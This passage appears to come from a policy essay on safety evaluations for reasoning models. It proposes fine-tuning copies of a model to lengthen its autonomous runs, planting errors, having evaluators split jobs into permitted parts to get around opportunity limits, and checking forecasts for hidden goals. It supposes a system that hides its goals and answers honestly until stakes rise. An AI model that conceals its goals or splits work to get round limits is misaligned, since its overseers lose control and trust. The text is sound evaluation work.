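A developer who wants to advance reasoning while withholding autonomy, or a regulator who must approve the plan, should measure how long the model's runs become after a deliberate attempt to lengthen them. An independent team could put the model in the best public harness, with automatic tests and the ability to rewind, then fine-tune copies on 100, 1,000 and 10,000 examples of error recovery. If a few hundred examples double the length of its runs, leaving out agent training provides little protection.

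The team should repeat this for each new reasoning model, using the same harness and examples. If each model needs fewer examples than the last to reach the same level of recovery, reasoning is making autonomy easier to add, even if the released versions all perform the same.

Time horizons don't show whether a model makes fewer errors or repairs them better, so evaluators should also measure its error rate and plant errors to test how often it detects and repairs them. About 200 planted errors per model would give an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the repair rate from 10% to 20%. Some of the planted errors should produce no error message, since a harness can't easily compensate for those.

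If the plan relies on limiting opportunity, evaluators should try to get around the limits. They could split a long job into permitted parts, let software check each part, and record how much of the job gets done without a person. They should also record irreversible actions in every run, including successful ones, and whether the agent acknowledged the risk before taking them.

A plan that relies on the system having no goals needs a different test. Evaluators could ask a predictor for many forecasts that would affect the outcome, such as election forecasts that voters will read before voting, and check whether its answers consistently favour particular outcomes. If they do, that would be strong evidence against the safety case, but finding no such pattern would be weaker evidence in its favour, because a system with hidden goals might answer honestly until the stakes were higher.

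The limits should be set before the results are known, and they should apply to the modified model. If a regulator allowed runs of up to 100 steps, the model with partly shared skills in the table would pass in its released form, at 99 steps, but would exceed the limit, at 154 steps, after someone improved its recovery.
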